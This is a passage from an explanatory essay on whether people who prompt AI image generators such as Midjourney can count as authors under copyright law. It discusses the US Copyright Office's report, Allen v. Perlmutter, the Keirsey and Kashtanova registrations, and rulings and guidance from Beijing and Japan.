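This is a good answer to the claim that luck alone can make someone an author, but it doesn't establish how much control is enough. The wildlife photographer makes a handful of decisions, and the animal supplies the pose and the moment. Someone who writes 200 words about viewpoint, costume and lighting makes many more decisions, but a generator may ignore some of the words, whereas the photographer's settings take effect every time.

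A photographer's copyright also doesn't cover everything in the picture. In a 2013 case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter, the court held that the copyright did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. If copyright applied to prompting in the same way, Allen might have a claim to whatever his prompts had determined, but not to the whole picture.

### When a prompt is more than an idea

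The Office's next premise is that prompts convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. This is plainly true of short prompts. The record in Allen's case includes twelve pictures Midjourney made from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All twelve show a green owl-shaped jug, but the jugs vary widely in shape, shade of green and eye colour.

Long prompts make a stronger case for authorship. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a person should count as the author if the instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect that person's "original conception". The Office accepts that a highly detailed prompt could contain the expressive elements the user wants, but objects that the prompt doesn't control how the system renders them. Its argument about detailed prompts therefore depends on how generators behave, which people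 can test.

The Office ran its own small test, asking Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and adding 18 other terms, such as "cinematic lighting" and "8k". The resulting image included the glasses and pipe but not the "highly detailed wood". The Office also pointed out that the prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed, pose or expression, and that nothing in it called for the human hand holding the newspaper.

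The missing wood is an instruction failure, while the breed is a case of underspecification. The Office counts both as lack of control, but only instruction failures should become rarer as generators improve. Even a generator that followed every instruction would have to fill in a breed if the user didn't specify one, and a picture always contains more detail than its prompt. Newer models follow prompts more closely, but that addresses only half of the Office's argument. The other half can also be challenged, since a landscape photographer doesn't specify every leaf, but better models won't settle the legal question of how many details an author may leave to a machine.

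### Different pictures from the same prompt

When the Office ran the cat prompt again, it got an image of a very different cat. The Office takes such variation as a further sign that users lack control.

But its own report notes that Midjourney users can fix the seed and get nearly identical pictures each time. Much of the variation therefore comes from a default setting, and turning that setting off gives the user no more control over the content. Someone who types in seed 123 doesn't know what image it will produce. Similarly, FLUX.1-dev, as described earlier, draws nearly the same woman each time it is asked for a portrait, though the user didn't choose her.

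The lawyers argue more carefully in their brief that randomness is no bar to copyright, but that if one prompt produces pictures with different compositions, lighting and colours, the prompt can't have determined those things. They are right, but similar pictures wouldn't prove that the prompt had determined them, because a model's tendencies can also make pictures alike. A better test of control is to keep the seed fixed, change one instruction, and see whether the picture changes accordingly, as Yue and Vance did with numbers.

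### Loaded dice

Allen's main argument was his persistence. The Office rejects it because copyright doesn't reward effort as such, and because a person who keeps revising a prompt is only "re-rolling" the dice, which yields more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. The Authors Guild had compared repeated prompting to "spinning a roulette wheel with infinite possibilities". A publishers' association disagreed, likening someone who prompts until the picture is right to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until it matches what they envisioned.

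The two comparisons differ over whether each attempt builds on the one before. Choosing one of 2,496 unrelated pictures conveys at most

$$\log_2 2496 \approx 11.3 \text{ bits}$$

of information, about as much as choosing one word from a vocabulary of 2,500. If a person instead kept one of four pictures in each round and the next round started from it, 624 choices could convey up to 2 × 624 = 1,248 bits. A painter works in the second way. Allen mostly worked in the first, apart from the variations at the end. The lawyers note that nothing in the record suggests his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th.

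The earlier images may well have affected how Allen wrote his later prompts. A person who sees a gloomy hall and adds "bright" to the prompt is not throwing the same dice again. In the copying experiments, about half of the improvement over repeated attempts could have come from having more pictures to choose from, and much of the rest probably came from better prompts. The dice comparison is therefore about half right as a description of prompting. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025), by the lawyer Barry Sookman, objects to how categorically the Office rules out authorship by prompting.

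The Copyright Office doesn't really need to compare repeated prompting to rolling dice, because it can rely on the comparison with commissioning an artist. A collector who rejects five sketches and gives clearer instructions each time has influenced the painting, perhaps a great deal, but isn't its author.

That leaves Allen's choice of the final picture. The Office agrees with Columbia's Kernochan Center that the "selection of a single output is not itself a creative act". This seems too strong as a description of what people do, since picking one picture out of thousands can take a good eye. But the law professor Daniel Gervais gives the example of someone who goes into a gallery wanting an elephant at sunset and finds a painting that fits. The buyer may have chosen well, but didn't paint the picture. A photographer who picks one frame out of 500, by contrast, took all 500. Allen concedes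 that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

Copyright can cover how a person selects and arranges AI-generated pictures. In 2023, the Office let Kristina Kashtanova keep a registration for the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, covering the text and the way Kashtanova had selected and arranged Midjourney's pictures around it. The registration did not cover the individual pictures, although Kashtanova reported using "hundreds or thousands" of prompts.

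All of this concerns older tools. The lawyers expressly excluded models released since early 2025, which let people edit a picture in plain English. Each instruction to such a model changes a picture the user has already shaped, so the comparison with dice fits much less well. The Office says greater control could lead it to a different conclusion, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI generated works* (2025) predicts that it will register more partly AI-generated works as the tools improve. But the Office also warns that automatic prompt rewriting could reduce control. The DALL-E 3 experiment supports that warning, since hidden rewriting removed more than half of the newer model's advantage.

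### A Single Piece of American Cheese

On 30 January 2025, the day after it published the report, the Office registered a picture made entirely from AI-generated material. Kent Keirsey, the head of the image-software company Invoke, had generated a woman's face that looks like fractured glass, then used masks to regenerate one area after another. He made about 35 such edits, including ones that gave the woman spaghetti for hair and added a slice of melted cheese. The Office first refused the application, but approved it after Invoke explained the process and sent a time-lapse video of it.

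The registration covers the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of material generated by artificial intelligence". Keirsey therefore has a claim against someone who copies the whole composition, but probably not against someone who takes only the cheese. Kashtanova got the same kind of protection for a comic, but here it applies within a single picture. In *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Authors Alliance also reads the Office's report as accepting selection and arrangement as a workable route to copyright.

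Keirsey's 35 edits earned a copyright registration when Allen's 624 prompts had not, because Keirsey decided where each new piece went and kept the rest of the picture. The video also let the Copyright Office see those decisions, whereas Allen wouldn't even show his prompts. Keirsey's registration is limited in much the way Allen's would have been, but a claim to the arrangement of a whole picture is worth more than a claim to some retouching.

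Still, the distinction is less clear than it looks, because each masked edit was itself a prompt followed by a choice among results. Keirsey was still relying on chance, only in a smaller area. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025) similarly objects that the Office can't separate selecting and editing from repeated prompting. The Office can answer that it protected only the placement of the pieces. No court seems to have tested the registration, which creates a presumption of validity that a defendant could challenge. Invoke also had a commercial reason to seek the registration, since it sells software for this kind of editing.

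### Allen v. Perlmutter

Allen sued the Copyright Office in federal court in Colorado in September 2024. He asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025, and the Office did the same in January 2026. McBrayer, a law firm that tracks such cases, expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. Allen was still asking the court to overturn the refusal in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and there seems to have been no ruling since.

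In the earlier case *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, an appeals court held that a machine can't be an author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That ruling doesn't settle Allen's case, because Stephen Thaler had named the machine as the author, while Allen says that he is the author himself. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement* (2026) therefore looks to Allen's case for guidance on how much a human has to contribute.

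We may learn little about image generators from the ruling. The judge decides independently what the Copyright Act means, but has to accept the Office's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, and can consider only the evidence the Office had at the time. The evidence about Midjourney is mostly the company's advice to users and a few sample pictures. The company warned users that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. One sample prompt was for a happy white bunny with low ears. Several of the resulting bunnies had upright ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

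These examples show that Midjourney often ignored instructions in 2022 and 2023, but nobody measured how often, and nobody could compare Allen's prompts with his picture. If the Office wins, it will mean that its view was lawful and reasonable on that evidence. It won't show that people couldn't steer Midjourney, or that they can't steer the models of late 2026. If Allen wins, it may be because the judge reads "author" more broadly, which wouldn't show how well the prompts worked. The Office also argues that the court could only tell it to reconsider the application, not order it to register the picture.

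Legal control is also different from getting the picture you wanted. A clumsy painter whose canvas looks nothing like the plan is still its author. A customer who commissions a portrait isn't its author, even if it comes out exactly as imagined, and users of a generator that matched their intentions perfectly could likewise have no copyright in the images.

### Beijing and Chiba

The Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in November 2023. A man named Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, and a blogger named Liu had used it to illustrate a poem without permission. The court held that Li was the author and awarded him 500 yuan.

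Li used about 150 prompt terms, many of them listing things to leave out, and changed the terms and settings after seeing the first results. The judges took these revisions as evidence of Li's aesthetic choices and judgment. Less than three months before their ruling, the US Copyright Office had treated similar behaviour as waiting for an acceptable result. The judges and the Office disagreed mainly about what makes someone an author, rather than about what image generators can do.

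The numbers in the two cases measure different things. Li's 150 is the number of words and phrases in a prompt, while Allen's 624 is the number of times he entered a prompt, and each prompt could have contained any number of terms.

In November 2025, police in Chiba Prefecture, Japan, referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors on suspicion of putting another man's Stable Diffusion picture on a book cover without permission. The police treated the picture as a copyrighted work. Its creator said he had used more than 20,000 prompts, far more than the 624 behind Théâtre D'opéra Spatial. At one a minute, that would take 333 hours, so he may have been counting separate terms or pictures made in batches. A police referral is much weaker than a judgment, because prosecutors can drop the case, and no court seems to have ruled on this one.

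Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs had already said in its 2024 guidance that the number of attempts doesn't count as a creative contribution by itself, but that revising the instructions after checking each result may. By that standard, twenty careful revisions might count even though 20,000 runs of the same prompt would not.
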